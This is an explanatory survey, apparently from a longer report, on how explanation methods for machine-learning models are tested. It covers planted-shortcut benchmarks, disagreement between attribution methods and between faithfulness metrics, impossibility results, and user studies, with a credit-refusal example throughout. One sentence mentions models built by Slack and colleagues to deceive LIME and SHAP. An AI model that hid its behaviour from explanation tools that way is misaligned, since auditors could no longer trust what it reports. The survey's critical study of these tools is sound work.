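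Testing on altered models has also revealed a problem in research on language models. Sparse autoencoders break a model's internal activity into many separate features, which another program then describes in words and scores. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied them to language models with random weights. In many settings, the scores were similar to those for trained models, so a high score doesn't show that the tool has found anything the model learned. Heap and colleagues recommend that researchers routinely report scores for a random model.

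### Planting the reasons

Scrambling can reveal that a method's explanations don't depend on the model, but it can't show that they give the right reasons for the model's output. To test that, researchers build cases in which they already know the reasons.

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues published such a framework in September 2026. It extends FunnyBirds, a 2023 collection of artificial bird pictures assembled from parts such as beaks, wings and tails, whose combination determines the species. The researchers can delete the wings and fill in the background exactly. The training pictures include birds with missing parts, so a wingless bird isn't strange to the network. The true importance of a part is

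g = f(x) − f(x without the part)

where f is the trained network's output. The answer key thus comes from the model and not from the rule that generated the labels, so it holds even for a network that classifies badly.

The framework has three kinds of data. For images, the researchers reduced the birds to black-and-white silhouettes. For time series, they traced each silhouette and recorded the distance from its centre to each point on the outline. For tabular data, they trained a network on three features, each between 0 and 1, with the label "yes" whenever

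0.5 sin(πx₁/2) + 0.25 sin(πx₂/2) + 0.125 sin(πx₃/2) > 0.6

Here the "removal" of a feature means lowering it by one step of 0.01.

They compared nine methods. The main score is the overlap between a method's attribution and the answer key, where 1 is a perfect match:

| Method | Silhouettes | Time series | Tabular |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.378 | – | 0.980 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.380 | – | 0.642 |
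| DeepLIFT (compares the network's activity with a baseline) | 0.380 | – | 0.636 |
| RISE (hides random parts of the input) | 0.343 | 0.522 | – |
| LIME | 0.293 | 0.442 | 0.560 |
| KernelSHAP (estimates Shapley values) | 0.342 | 0.007 | 0.601 |
| T-SHAP, sliding windows | – | 0.424 | – |
| T-SHAP, regions of interest | – | 0.386 | – |
| LORE (fits local rules) | – | – | 0.784 |

On silhouettes, the differences between methods are much smaller than the variation from picture to picture. LIME came last on overlap but first on a measure of how well a method separates relevant from irrelevant pixels. It scored 0.932 on that measure, where chance is 0.5. LIME found the bird but not the parts of the bird that mattered. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues explain that it first divides the picture into segments, which separates the bird from the background.

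The gradient's 0.980 is less impressive than it looks, because the answer key computes almost the same thing. It divides the change caused by one small step by the size of the step, which is very nearly a gradient. The key is also an odd measure of importance. When x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0.5 and x₃ = 1, the planted sum is about 0.80. Setting x₁ to 0 would reduce the sum to 0.30 and change the answer to "no", while setting x₂ or x₃ to 0 would not change the answer. But the sine curve is flat near 1, so one small step in x₁ barely changes the sum. If the network follows the planted sum, the key gives about 97% of the importance to x₂.

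Planting reasons in a model also leaves open what an attribution should mean. For the small loan model, removing one factor at a time gives attribution B. If B were the answer key, attribution A, scaled to add up to 1, would overlap with it by only 0.83, although A describes the same formula correctly.

### A planted shortcut and a planted rule

Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, added shortcuts to real photographs. They took pairs of bird species that are hard to tell apart and assigned the two labels at random, so nothing about the bird could predict the label. Then they altered every photograph that had one of the two labels, for example by adding a watermark or by blurring, brightening, recolouring or adding noise to part of it. A network that predicts these labels well therefore has to use the alteration.

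Of the 100 trained networks, 70 reached more than 95% accuracy. For those, nearly all of the attribution should have fallen on the region where the alteration could appear. SHAP did best, with 69% on average, but a random heat map would have scored about 40%, because the region covered 40% of the picture on average. The methods often found a watermark when it was present but missed the region when the network had relied on its absence.

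They did the same with beer reviews. They labelled the reviews at random, then changed every "a", "an" and "the" to "the" in reviews with one label and to "a" in the others. The network's accuracy was over 97%, so it must have been using these words. The articles made up 7.9% of the text but received only 8.6% of the attention weight, which is one more reason to doubt attention as an explanation.

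*A Novel Approach for Benchmarking Local Binary Classification XAI Methods* (Moustafa, July 2025) presents a benchmark for tabular data. Each dataset has 10,000 rows, 48 features and a mix of 2 to 12 rules, such as "the label depends on the sum of these five squares". It also records which rule and features produced each row's label. Moustafa generated 4,082 datasets, trained a standard model such as a random forest on each, and kept 11 that ranged from the easiest to the hardest for the model. An explanation scores well if it lists the recorded features in the right order and leaves out the others. The first trial compared LIME with Anchor, a method that explains decisions with short rules, and found differences but reported no figures.

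This answer key describes how the data was generated, not what the model uses. If the forest never learned a rule, an accurate explanation won't mention that rule's features, and the benchmark will score it as wrong. This is most likely on the datasets where the forest performs worst, which the overall score appears to weight most heavily.

### From planted reasons to natural ones

A bank wants to know about its own model, whose reasons nobody planted. To learn anything from these benchmarks, it has to argue roughly as follows:

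1. The method finds the reasons that researchers planted.
2. Natural models resemble the planted ones in the ways that matter to the method.
3. Therefore the method finds the reasons of natural models.

The first premise is only partly true of any method above. The second has two difficulties, and reducing one tends to increase the other.

It is hard to confirm that an altered model uses the planted feature and nothing else. For an early image benchmark, Yang and Kim trained networks on a specially made dataset to give features a known relative importance (*Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, 2019). Zhou and colleagues object that if both an object and its background predict the label, a network can predict it without using the object, and a heat map that correctly leaves the object out would be marked down. On another dataset, where a correct explanation was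 meant to highlight only the background, they found that a network could reach high accuracy from the background alone, the foreground alone or both.

In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) placed relevant objects in the centre and at the edge of each picture and trained a network to 100% accuracy on its training data. The network used only the objects at the edge. A benchmark that scored explanations on whether they highlighted both objects would have penalised every accurate explanation of that network.

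Random labels largely solve this problem, since no other feature can predict them. Researchers then know which region of the picture the network must use, but not which pixels within it. Zhang, Li and colleagues set the weights of a 17-layer network by hand. It detects a few colours, counts the pixels of each and outputs the most common one, so the researchers know what every pixel contributes.

In this network, Integrated Gradients passed when it used the true background colour as its baseline, but failed with black, a common default that was only slightly different. Whether LIME passed depended on the program that segmented the picture. A version of SHAP found the relevant pixels but often got their signs wrong. The researchers could pick the right baseline because they had built the pictures, but a bank usually can't be sure which baseline is right.

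The other difficulty is that these models may not resemble natural ones. The colour-counting network was not trained, and its developers concede that it does not fully resemble a trained network. Networks with a planted shortcut are closer to natural ones, but they still have one strong reason for their predictions, whereas a natural model may combine many weak, overlapping reasons.

Zhou and colleagues tried to narrow that gap by letting each photograph keep its original label with probability r instead of assigning labels at random. As r rises from 0.5 to 1, the bird itself becomes more informative, as in a natural dataset. For a near-perfect network, they calculate from Shapley values that the planted feature should get a share of at least 1.5 − r. This minimum falls from 100% when r is 0.5 to 50% when r is 1, so the benchmark can rule out fewer explanations as the data become more natural.

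Their results also give direct evidence about whether success with one alteration transfers to others. SHAP's share rose steadily with the network's accuracy for watermarks, but not reliably for the other alterations. If success with a watermark doesn't carry over to a blur in the same kind of photograph and network, it is hard to assume that it carries over to what a credit model learned from data about applicants.

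A failure is more informative than a success because most of these methods are supposed to work on any network of a given type. One clear failure on such a network refutes that general claim, whereas a success shows only that the method worked on that network. But a failure may come from a poor setting or an odd answer key, as the sine example shows, so it is worth finding the cause before discarding the method.

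The best way to support the second premise is to plant reasons in a model very similar to the one in question. Zhou and colleagues recommend a "dry run" before analysing a real model. A bank could take its own past applications, label a random half of them as defaults, add a particular branch code to that half, and train its usual kind of model. If the model predicts the random labels on new applications prepared in the same way, it must be using the code. The program that writes the refusal letters should then name the code.

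The bank would learn how well its program finds one strong reason that acts alone. The program might still mishandle joint effects, such as that of short history and high utilization in the loan model. To test that, the bank would have to plant two codes that affect the model's output only when they appear together, and decide beforehand whether the right answer looks like attribution A or attribution B.

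## Why measures of accuracy disagree, and what can be concluded

A bank that plants two codes in its data has to decide in advance whether attribution A or attribution B counts as correct. In everyday use, people rarely make that decision. They run several explanation methods on the same prediction and hope the explanations match.

### Disagreement between explanation methods

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at US technology and finance companies. Almost always, 22 of them ran more than one explanation method on a prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. They were bothered when two methods named different top features, ranked them differently or gave them opposite signs. One had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan denial in one explanation and against it in another. Differences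 in the numbers themselves didn't bother them, since 24 of the 25 thought that numbers from different methods can't be compared.

The researchers then compared six methods on tables, text and images. For a neural network trained on the COMPAS data about defendants, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had a negative rank correlation for several defendants, so features near the top of one method's ranking tended to be near the bottom of the other's. The methods disagreed more on German Credit, which has 20 features instead of 7. On news articles, most pairs put fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words in the same position. On images, LIME and KernelSHAP, a version of SHAP, had a correlation of 0.90 when they scored large segments of each picture. But Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of a picture, had a correlation of 0.001 on single pixels.

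These figures don't measure how many of the explanations were wrong. Attribution A's top two features are delinquency and inquiries, and attribution B's are history and utilization. Because the two pairs have no features in common, they get the worst possible score on the study's measure of shared top features, even though both attributions are correct.

In a second study, 25 researchers and practitioners saw pairs of explanations for the same defendant and chose which they would rely on. They chose KernelSHAP in 66.7% of the disagreements it was part of, but gradient times input in only 7.0% of its own. About a third of their reasons concerned a method's theory or how recent it was, and another third were that an explanation matched the participant's intuition, which is a judgement of plausibility. Of the 14 participants who had met such disagreements in their own work, seven had a personal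 rule for choosing a method, five had no way to resolve the conflict, and two suggested using a measure such as fidelity.

### Disagreement between measures

Using a measure is the sensible choice only if measures agree about which explanation is better. Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, tested this on one image classifier, with heat maps from four explanation methods and an edge detector for 10,000 pictures. They used three measures:

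- how fast the classifier's confidence falls when the tester replaces the most relevant pixels first (faster is better);
- how fast it falls when the tester replaces the least relevant pixels first (slower is better);
- the correlation between each pixel's attribution and the effect of changing that pixel alone.

The two orders of removal gave opposite rankings. SHAP and gradient times input did best when the most relevant pixels were removed first. When the least relevant pixels were removed first, gradient times input came last, and the edge detector, which does not use the classifier, was among the best. An edge map marks large blocks of uniform colour as irrelevant, and replacing those blocks with the average colour removes little that the classifier needs.

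Scores for individual pictures conflicted too. The correlation between the two removal scores ranged from 0.11 to 0.77, depending on the explanation method. Because a high score is good in one test and bad in the other, these positive correlations mean that a method's heat maps tended to do badly in one order on the pictures where they did well in the other. The classifier probably loses confidence easily on some pictures, whichever pixels the tester replaces.

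Tomsett and colleagues also asked whether each measure ranks the methods in the same order from picture to picture. They used Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic for agreement between examiners:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means the measure ranked the methods the same way on every picture, and 0 means its rankings were no more consistent than chance. Researchers often treat values below 0.65 as unreliable, and the highest value in this study was 0.48. A low alpha doesn't necessarily mean the measure is flawed, since one method might really be more accurate on frogs and another on trucks. In either case, an average over 10,000 pictures is a poor guide to which heat map to trust for the next one. The study covered one network, and Tomsett and colleagues present it as an example of measures being unreliable, not as proof that they always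 are.

In *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics*, Barr, Fatsi and colleagues at Capital One (2023) found similar conflicts in tabular data. They first tested three measures on a logistic regression, whose correct attributions follow from its coefficients. They shuffled a growing share of the attributions between rows, which should make a good measure's score steadily worse. Only the score from ablation, which disturbs features in order of importance and tracks the model's performance, behaved this way. The prediction gap on important features moved up and down. Bottleneck distance, which compares the overall shape of one set of explanations with the shapes of others, barely changed until half the rows were wrong.

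On real datasets, the three measures showed little agreement about which explanations were best. The prediction gap also depended heavily on its settings. For a neural network that detects spam, the best reference input for Integrated Gradients changed when the tester disturbed 12 features and again at 42. With one kind of noise, random attributions scored better than some real ones.

The problem also affects other kinds of explanation. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) applied two pass-or-fail tests of faithfulness to explanations that four language models wrote for common-sense questions. The tests disagreed on 48% of cases on average, and on 54% for the largest Llama model. For comparison, two unrelated tests that each passed half of the explanations would disagree on 50%. Shanklin and colleagues quote two discouraging conclusions from 2025. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues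 judged some measures "not reliable enough to be used in real scenarios", and Azzolin and colleagues doubted whether faithfulness is a sensible goal for some networks that process graphs.

### Testing the measures themselves

Barr and colleagues could detect the prediction gap's failures because they knew the correct explanations. In *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI*, Hedström, Bommer and colleagues (2023) explain why this is usually impossible. When the correct explanation is unknown, nobody can check an explanation directly, so nobody can check whether a measure has scored it correctly. In their example, one measure ranked plain gradients first of three methods and another ranked them last.

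Their solution, a framework called MetaQuantus, tests a measure's reliability instead of its validity. A bathroom scale that always reads five kilograms too high is reliable but not valid. MetaQuantus uses the same two criteria for measures that Hedström's later paper used for scrambling tests. The results should change clearly after a large disturbance but hardly at all after a minor one, meaning one that leaves the model's output almost the same.

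A measure that doesn't meet both demands is suspect, but meeting both is only weak evidence that it measures accuracy. A measure that ignored the explanation and returned only the model's confidence would meet both demands as stated, because a minor disturbance by definition leaves the output nearly unchanged.

*A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (2022) tries to get closer to validity with a quantity called diagnosticity:

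diagnosticity = P(the measure prefers u to v, given that u is more faithful than v)

It is hard to find pairs in which one explanation is known to be more faithful. According to Shanklin and colleagues, the study compared faithful explanations with random ones. A measure that can't distinguish between those is useless, but one that can may still not help users, who usually have to choose between two serious candidates, like A and B.

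### Why a second method's agreement is weak evidence

If measures are unreliable, agreement between explanation methods is a weak substitute, because different methods often rely on similar calculations. In Krishna and colleagues' experiments on tabular data, plain gradients consistently agreed with SmoothGrad, which is an average of gradients. Gradient times input consistently agreed with Integrated Gradients, which also multiplies gradients by a difference in inputs. Methods from different pairs disagreed strongly.

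Methods that otherwise differ can agree perfectly because they share a reference case. In the small loan model, if the reference is an approved applicant who also had high utilization, Shapley values give short history all 4 points of the joint effect and utilization none. Replacing one factor at a time gives the same attribution. Yet the score would fall by 4 if the refused applicant brought utilization down, so a lender would be wrong to conclude from the match that utilization played no part in the refusal.

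Models built to deceive are another common cause. Slack and colleagues built models that misled both LIME and SHAP, because both methods query a model with altered inputs. Training can also produce agreement. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) gives developers a way to control, during training, how much explanation methods disagree about a model. This may make the model less confusing for users, but the methods' agreement is then no longer independent evidence that they are right.

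Taking a majority vote doesn't help either. Bottleneck distance amounts to a majority vote, since it favours the set of explanations closest to all the others. Barr and colleagues point out that if most of the candidate sets are bad, it will probably select a bad one.

### The three parts of a measure

Shanklin and colleagues ask what the measures disagree about. They write each measure in the same form:

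faithfulness of e = A over comparisons ω [ ℓ(ω) ]

Here e is the explanation. Each comparison ω sets the original input against a changed one, the rule ℓ assesses how the model responded to the change, and A combines the assessments into one number. Five familiar measures look like this:

| Measure | Comparisons made | Rule for each response | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | Random changes to the input | Squared gap between the predicted and actual fall, with a minus sign | Average |
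| Faithfulness correlation | Random sets of features, all the same size, moved to baseline | Actual fall, paired with the sum of the attributions | Correlation |
| Comprehensiveness | Named features removed | Fall in the score | Only one comparison |
| Most relevant first | Top-ranked features removed in growing sets | Fall in the score | Average |
| Sufficiency | Only the named features kept | Fall in the score, with a minus sign | Only one comparison |

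Shanklin and colleagues set conditions to keep the three parts separate. The tester may not use the model's responses to choose comparisons. The rule may use only the model's scores for the original and changed inputs. A better assessment of one comparison may never lower the total, and the explanation must affect the result in at least one case. A rewritten measure must also rank every pair of explanations exactly as the original did. They rewrote eight measures under these conditions.

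The table shows that comprehensiveness and most-relevant-first removal use the same rule and differ only in which inputs they compare. Other pairs of measures test different things. Shanklin and colleagues built a model with four features and three attributions of the same output. One attribution ranked first on infidelity, another on sufficiency and the third on comprehensiveness.

### Where the disagreement comes from

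Measures of accuracy might disagree for any of three reasons. First, people may mean different things by "faithful". Some might call an explanation faithful only if it matches the model's internal computation, while others might require only that removing the named features lowers the model's score. Second, the measurements may be noisy, as when two thermometers in the same room show 19 and 21 degrees. Third, everyone may share one requirement, but the requirement may be incomplete. "This car uses little fuel" is incomplete because it doesn't specify where the car is driven, and one car can use less fuel than another in town but more on the motorway, without any error in the measurements.

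Shanklin and colleagues argue that faithfulness is like the claim about fuel:

1. All eight measures judge an explanation by the model's scores for the original and changed inputs. They share a standard of accuracy, so the conflict isn't between rival concepts.
2. Each rewritten measure reproduces the ranking of its original exactly. The measures therefore define different quantities and are not noisy estimates of the same one.
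3. The differences that remain concern what the explanation claims about the model, which changes to the input the claim covers, and how to combine the results.
4. Apart from the eight measures, accuracy always needs a definite claim to check. A list of selected features can mean that the output depended on them or that they were enough to produce it. An attribution can be a forecast, a ranking or a way of selecting features.

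They conclude that evaluators should choose the claim that suits the explanation's use and justify that choice, rather than look for the one correct measure. They apply this to credit refusals in the US, where the purpose of the refusal notice settles some of the choices but not all. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* had also called the requirement incomplete earlier, but proposed completing it with the causal story that people read into an explanation.

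The fourth premise is the strongest, and attributions A and B support it, since both are true under one reading and false under another. The first premise is weaker than it looks because it depends on which measures the conditions admit. A measure based on the model's internal computation could not satisfy a rule that uses only the model's scores, so we should expect the eight measures to share a standard based on behaviour. People who care about the internal computation may still hold a rival concept.

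The second premise applies to the measures as defined, but in practice they are also noisy. When Tomsett and colleagues replaced pixels with random colours instead of the average colour, some methods changed places in the ranking. If the tester only wanted to remove information and had no reason to prefer either replacement, the change looks more like measurement error than like two different claims. Shanklin and colleagues accept that the choice of replacement value can lead to either.

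Their analysis covers attributions and selected features for single predictions, but not tests that change the model, such as ROAR. They think something similar may hold for counterfactuals, but they don't work it out.

### The case for formal problems

Haufe and colleagues agree that an explanation needs a definite claim, but want researchers to state that claim before designing the method. They complain that LIME came without any definition of the correct features, so the program itself became the definition of importance. They propose finding out what users need to know, turning that into a mathematical problem, designing a method to solve it, and then checking the method by proof and on data with known answers.

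They also object that testing a claim about the model alone isn't enough for most purposes. In their simplest example, the model X₁ + X₂ uses X₂ only to remove a nuisance from X₁. Removing X₂ makes the predictions worse, so an explanation that marks X₂ as important scores well on a perturbation test. Neither the explanation method nor the test can show that X₂ only removes a nuisance. A hiring model may give weight to an applicant's sex either because it favours one sex or because it is correcting another feature that sex distorts. A regulator needs to know which is true, and can't find out by testing the model alone.

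A proposed minimum requirement is that a feature marked as important must have a statistical association with the outcome the model predicts. This would exclude X₂, but it seems too strict for interactions. Suppose that two independent conditions each apply to half of all borrowers, and that borrowers default when exactly one of them holds. Neither condition is associated with default by itself, but together they determine it. A method that marks both as important would fail the requirement even though it is right about both the data and the model.

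Haufe and colleagues concede that nobody can prove that a formal problem captures what people wanted to know, and recommend that specialists from several fields agree on it. Shanklin and colleagues call for a similar judgement about use. In practice, though, Haufe and colleagues would often add claims about the data, which a test of accuracy in NIST's sense doesn't cover.

### Impossibility results

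Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that some popular attribution methods can't show what happens to a model's output if a feature changes a little, although people often use them for this. Their theorem covers methods that are complete and linear, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over the reference cases. It is linear if, when a model just adds up separate effects of its features, each feature's attribution depends only on its own effect.

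Suppose a lender's model computes a score by adding up a separate effect for each input, including credit utilization, the share of available credit an applicant uses. A refused applicant has a utilization of 60%, and the reference applicant has 10%. Consider two such models in which the effect of utilization is 0 points at 10% and 2 points at 60%. In the first, the effect rises steadily between those values. In the second, it rises to 3 points at 40%, then falls steadily to 2 at 60%. Every complete and linear method gives utilization an attribution of 2 in both models. But reducing utilization from 60% to 50% lowers the applicant's score by 0.4 in the first model and raises it by 0.5 in the second.

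The general proof works in the same way. For any attribution and any behaviour close to the applicant, there is a model that has both, because its behaviour further away can be chosen to produce that attribution. Any rule that uses the attribution to decide whether a score rises or falls with a feature has one worst-case success rate on models where the score rises and another on models where it falls. These two rates can't add up to more than 1, which is the total that tossing a coin achieves.

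A worst case might never occur in practice, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments on eight datasets, training ten neural networks on each. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing at identifying which way to change a feature and whether the output was sensitive to it. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME could do better on simple tabular data, but no method did much better than guessing on images.

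The theorem requires features that can vary gradually and a type of model flexible enough to represent nonlinear relationships, so it doesn't apply to linear models or to the small loan model with its four yes-or-no factors. It also doesn't make the attribution of 2 false, since utilization did add 2 points compared with the reference applicant. The error is to read that number as a forecast of what a small change in utilization would do, which supports the view that a number should be reported with the claim it is meant to support. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task first and then querying the model repeatedly. For the refused applicant, that means running the application again with utilization at 50%.

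*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a different impossibility result, for very simple functions with one group of correlated features, and proposes giving attributions to groups instead of individual features. In the loan model, the lender could give 4 points to "short history together with high utilization" and say that removing either one removes all 4. That explanation correctly predicts the score for all 16 combinations of factors, which no set of four separate numbers can do.

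*The Attribution Impossibility* gives a four-line, computer-checked proof that no ranking of correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete when equally good models rely on those features differently. Suppose one model relies more on feature A and an equally good model relies more on feature B. A faithful ranking must put A first for one model and B first for the other. A stable ranking must be the same for both models, and a complete ranking must put one of the two features ahead of the other. A bank explaining a particular refusal should give up stability or completeness rather than faithfulness, since the applicant needs to know about the model used in their case.

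### Models that serve as their own explanation

Cynthia Rudin's 2019 paper *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* proposes using models that don't need a post hoc explanation, which would avoid most of these problems. Rudin argues that a post hoc explanation must be wrong somewhere, because if it always matched the model, it could replace the model. Rudin adds that when the data consist of meaningful features, as in lending or criminal justice, a simple model is often about as accurate as a complicated one. If so, a lender gains little accuracy by choosing a model whose reasoning can't be checked.

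This argument is strong for high-stakes decisions based on data in tables, but weaker for photographs or free text, where complicated models usually perform clearly better. Haufe and colleagues also argue that simplicity doesn't settle how to interpret a model. Even with a model as simple as X₁ + X₂, a reader may wrongly conclude that X₂ helps predict the outcome by itself. They do accept that a model with few features leaves less to investigate. Krishna and colleagues cite a study by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and co-workers, which found that supposedly interpretable models can make people less able to notice and correct a model's mistakes.

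The loan model is itself interpretable, and publishing its formula would be a perfectly accurate explanation. But a letter with room for two reasons can only summarise the formula, and the formula doesn't determine whether to name A's top two factors or B's. Rudin's proposal removes the doubt about what the model computes, so anyone can check the summary against the formula once somebody has decided what the summary claims.

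### What an evaluator can conclude

When several measures favour the same explanation, the evaluator should check how much they have in common. Comprehensiveness and most-relevant-first removal both test whether removing the top-ranked features lowers the score, and will often agree for that reason alone. Agreement means more when the measures have different weaknesses. Suppose a lender's refusal letter names delinquency. Deleting the delinquency lowers the score, and delinquency also predicts refusals well among the lender's real records. The deletion test might have misled because the altered application was unusual, but the test on real records doesn't have that weakness. The deletion test can in turn distinguish the delinquency from the debt collector's note that always accompanies it, which the records alone can't do. Together, the two results are good evidence that the model relied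 on delinquency, though not that delinquency causes default.

When measures conflict, noise is the easiest cause to rule out. The evaluator can repeat each test with new random draws and other reasonable replacement values. If the explanation that scores best changes, that test doesn't support a conclusion about which explanation is better. The evaluator can also use Barr and colleagues' check, which shuffles a growing share of the explanations between applicants. If the scores on a measure don't get worse, either the measure is insensitive or the original explanations were no better than shuffled ones.

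If the measures still disagree, they are probably testing different claims, and the evaluator should choose between them based on the wording of the explanation. If the lender's letter promises a certain improvement from correcting one item, the evaluator should use a test that changes one item at a time. If the lender hasn't said what its numbers mean, the evaluator can report which readings are true but can't call the explanation accurate without qualification. Averaging the scores would hide the disagreement, because the result would depend on which measures were included. The lender should also commit to a claim and a measure before seeing any results. Haufe and colleagues note that developers can otherwise make their own method look faithful by choosing a favourable measure.

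Some explanations are inaccurate by every reasonable measure. Suppose a letter gives low income as the only reason, but the loan model never uses income. Deleting income then leaves the score unchanged, which is the worst possible result for comprehensiveness, and keeping only income loses all 9.5 points, which is the worst possible result for sufficiency. The lender can't excuse these results by pointing out that experts disagree about how to measure accuracy.

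## Meaningfulness tested by what readers can do

An explanation is meaningful only if its intended recipient understands it, so an accurate explanation can be meaningful to one reader and not to another. Phillips and colleagues add that what a person finds meaningful changes as they gain experience with a system.

Testing this doesn't require a reference explanation either. Someone who understands a model should be able to say what it will do, and the model's real output shows whether they are right. Suppose again that the lender refuses anyone who scores at least 5 points above an applicant with no adverse factors. The refused applicant has all four factors and scores 9.5. A tester gives people attribution A or attribution B and asks what the lender would decide if some of the factors were gone. People who simply subtract the numbers will answer as follows:

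| Factors removed | Model's score and decision | Answer from A | Answer from B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delinquency | 6.5, refuse | 6.5, refuse | 6.5, refuse |
| Short history, recent inquiries | 3, approve | 5, refuse | 3, approve |
| Short history, high utilization | 5.5, refuse | 5.5, refuse | 1.5, approve |

Each attribution leads to one wrong answer. The test shows that readers misunderstand the model, but not whether the explanation or the reader caused the misunderstanding.

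### Three levels of testing

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, sort tests by how close they come to real use:

- Application-grounded tests give real users their real task. For example, doctors diagnose patients with the help of the explanations.
- Human-grounded tests give people a simplified task, such as predicting a model's output or choosing the better of two explanations. The participants can be laypeople, who are cheaper to recruit than doctors.
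- Functionally-grounded tests involve no people. They measure a formal property that is supposed to make a model easy to understand, such as the depth of a decision tree.

For refusal letters, an application-grounded test would follow real applicants and see what they do after reading the letter. Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend comparing the results of such tests with how well people do when the explanation comes from another person.

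The cheaper tests are useful only if their results carry over to real use. Doshi-Velez and Kim listed whether they do as an open problem. They suggested building a large table of how well each explanation method works on each real task, then looking for what similar tasks have in common, but filling in each cell would take a real experiment. Later experiments have directly tested parts of the connection between the cheaper tests and real use, with discouraging results.

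### Predicting the model

In forward simulation, people see an input and predict the model's output. In counterfactual simulation, they see an input, the model's output and an explanation, then predict the output for a changed version of the input. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) still uses these two definitions.

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, ran both tests with 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. One model judged whether film reviews were positive, and the other used census data to predict whether people earned over $50,000. The forward test had four steps:

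1. The student studied 16 examples with the model's predictions but no explanations.
2. The student predicted the model's output for 16 or 32 new inputs.
3. The student studied the same 16 examples again, this time with explanations.
4. The student predicted the outputs for the same new inputs again.

Hase and Bansal use the change in accuracy between steps 2 and 4 to measure what the explanations added, but by step 4 the students had also had more practice and a second look at the examples.

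The researchers tried to stop students from scoring well for the wrong reasons. A LIME explanation includes the model's predicted probability, which gives away the answer for the input it explains, so the forward test used other inputs. They also made sure that the model was wrong on half of the inputs, so that students couldn't succeed just by finding the true answer.

In 20 comparisons, only two of the five explanation methods clearly helped, each in one comparison. On the census data, LIME raised accuracy by 11.3 percentage points from an average of about 71%, with a margin of error of 8.8 points. A method that shows a similar typical case raised accuracy in counterfactual simulation by 9.5 points from about 63%, with a margin of 8.6. At the usual 5% threshold, about one comparison in 20 would show a gain by chance. The margins were also wide enough that the tests could have missed real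 benefits from the other methods.

In one example of how the explanations failed, the model rated a review that began "A bittersweet film" as positive, and the explanation method Anchor gave the word "bittersweet" as a sufficient reason. Students then had to predict the model's output for a version that began "A teary film". Anchor's rule applied only when "bittersweet" was present, so it couldn't help them.

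Written reasons from language models have not done much better. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, asked 28 volunteers to predict how GPT-4, a model from 2023, would answer yes-or-no questions. The volunteers first saw GPT-4's answer to a related question, and then saw its explanation as well. Their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, or about 15 more correct answers out of 700. The paper's abstract says that explanations "consistently improve" accuracy, which is too strong for the human readers. Depending on how the researchers had changed the original question, the effect ranged from a loss of 2 points to a gain of 6. (Language models that took the test as simulated readers gained much more, but they matched the volunteers' predictions only about 60% of the time.)

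### When seeing more of the model gets in the way

A lender might try to make its model meaningful by showing people the whole formula. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested this idea in four experiments with 3,800 people in total. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear model that had either two or eight features. Some saw the formula, while others saw only the predictions. Everyone saw the same predictions for the same apartments, so only the presentation of the model differed.

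In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the two-feature formula were best at predicting the model's output, those who saw no formula did less well, and those who saw the eight-feature formula were worst. Phillips and colleagues summarise the study as evidence that less information could help people simulate a model better, which is right about the eight-feature formula but not the two-feature one.

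Being able to predict the model didn't help people use it. On ordinary apartments, the model was more accurate than people were, so they would have made better estimates by following it closely. But those who saw the two-feature formula followed their model no more closely than those who saw only the predictions of the eight-feature model.

The formulas also made it harder to catch a large mistake. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so its price for a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms was far too high. People who could see a formula stayed closer to that price than people who couldn't. A second experiment, with 750 people and prices typical of the whole US, gave the same result.

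Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the formula distracted people from the odd apartment. In the third experiment, 1,000 people estimated every price before they saw the model, and the formula no longer affected how well they corrected the mistake. In the fourth, with 800 people, the harm reappeared but went away when a message warned that the combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual. These results fit the suspicion, although the third experiment also changed which earlier estimate people had in front of them, which may have influenced their final answers.

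In these experiments, a visible formula with few features was easy to simulate, but that did not help people decide when to trust it. A formal property can therefore be a poor substitute for a test with people. All four experiments used laypeople and one kind of model, so they don't show that formulas harm experts.

### Making decisions with the model's help

Predicting a model's output is a simplified task, since most people use a model to help them decide something else. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) compared the two tasks. Participants saw pictures of meals and a simulated AI's judgements of whether fat made up more than a given share of the nutrients. The AI was right about three times in four. It explained its judgements with either pictures of similar meals or a list of the ingredients it had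 recognised.

In one experiment, 183 people predicted the AI's judgement. In the other, 102 people judged the meals themselves, most of them with the AI's help. The two experiments favoured different explanations:

| | Similar meals | Ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when predicting the AI | 64% | 64% |
| Preferred by people predicting the AI | 62% | 38% |
| Preferred by people judging meals | 37% | 63% |
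| Accuracy in judging meals when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Accuracy in judging meals when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

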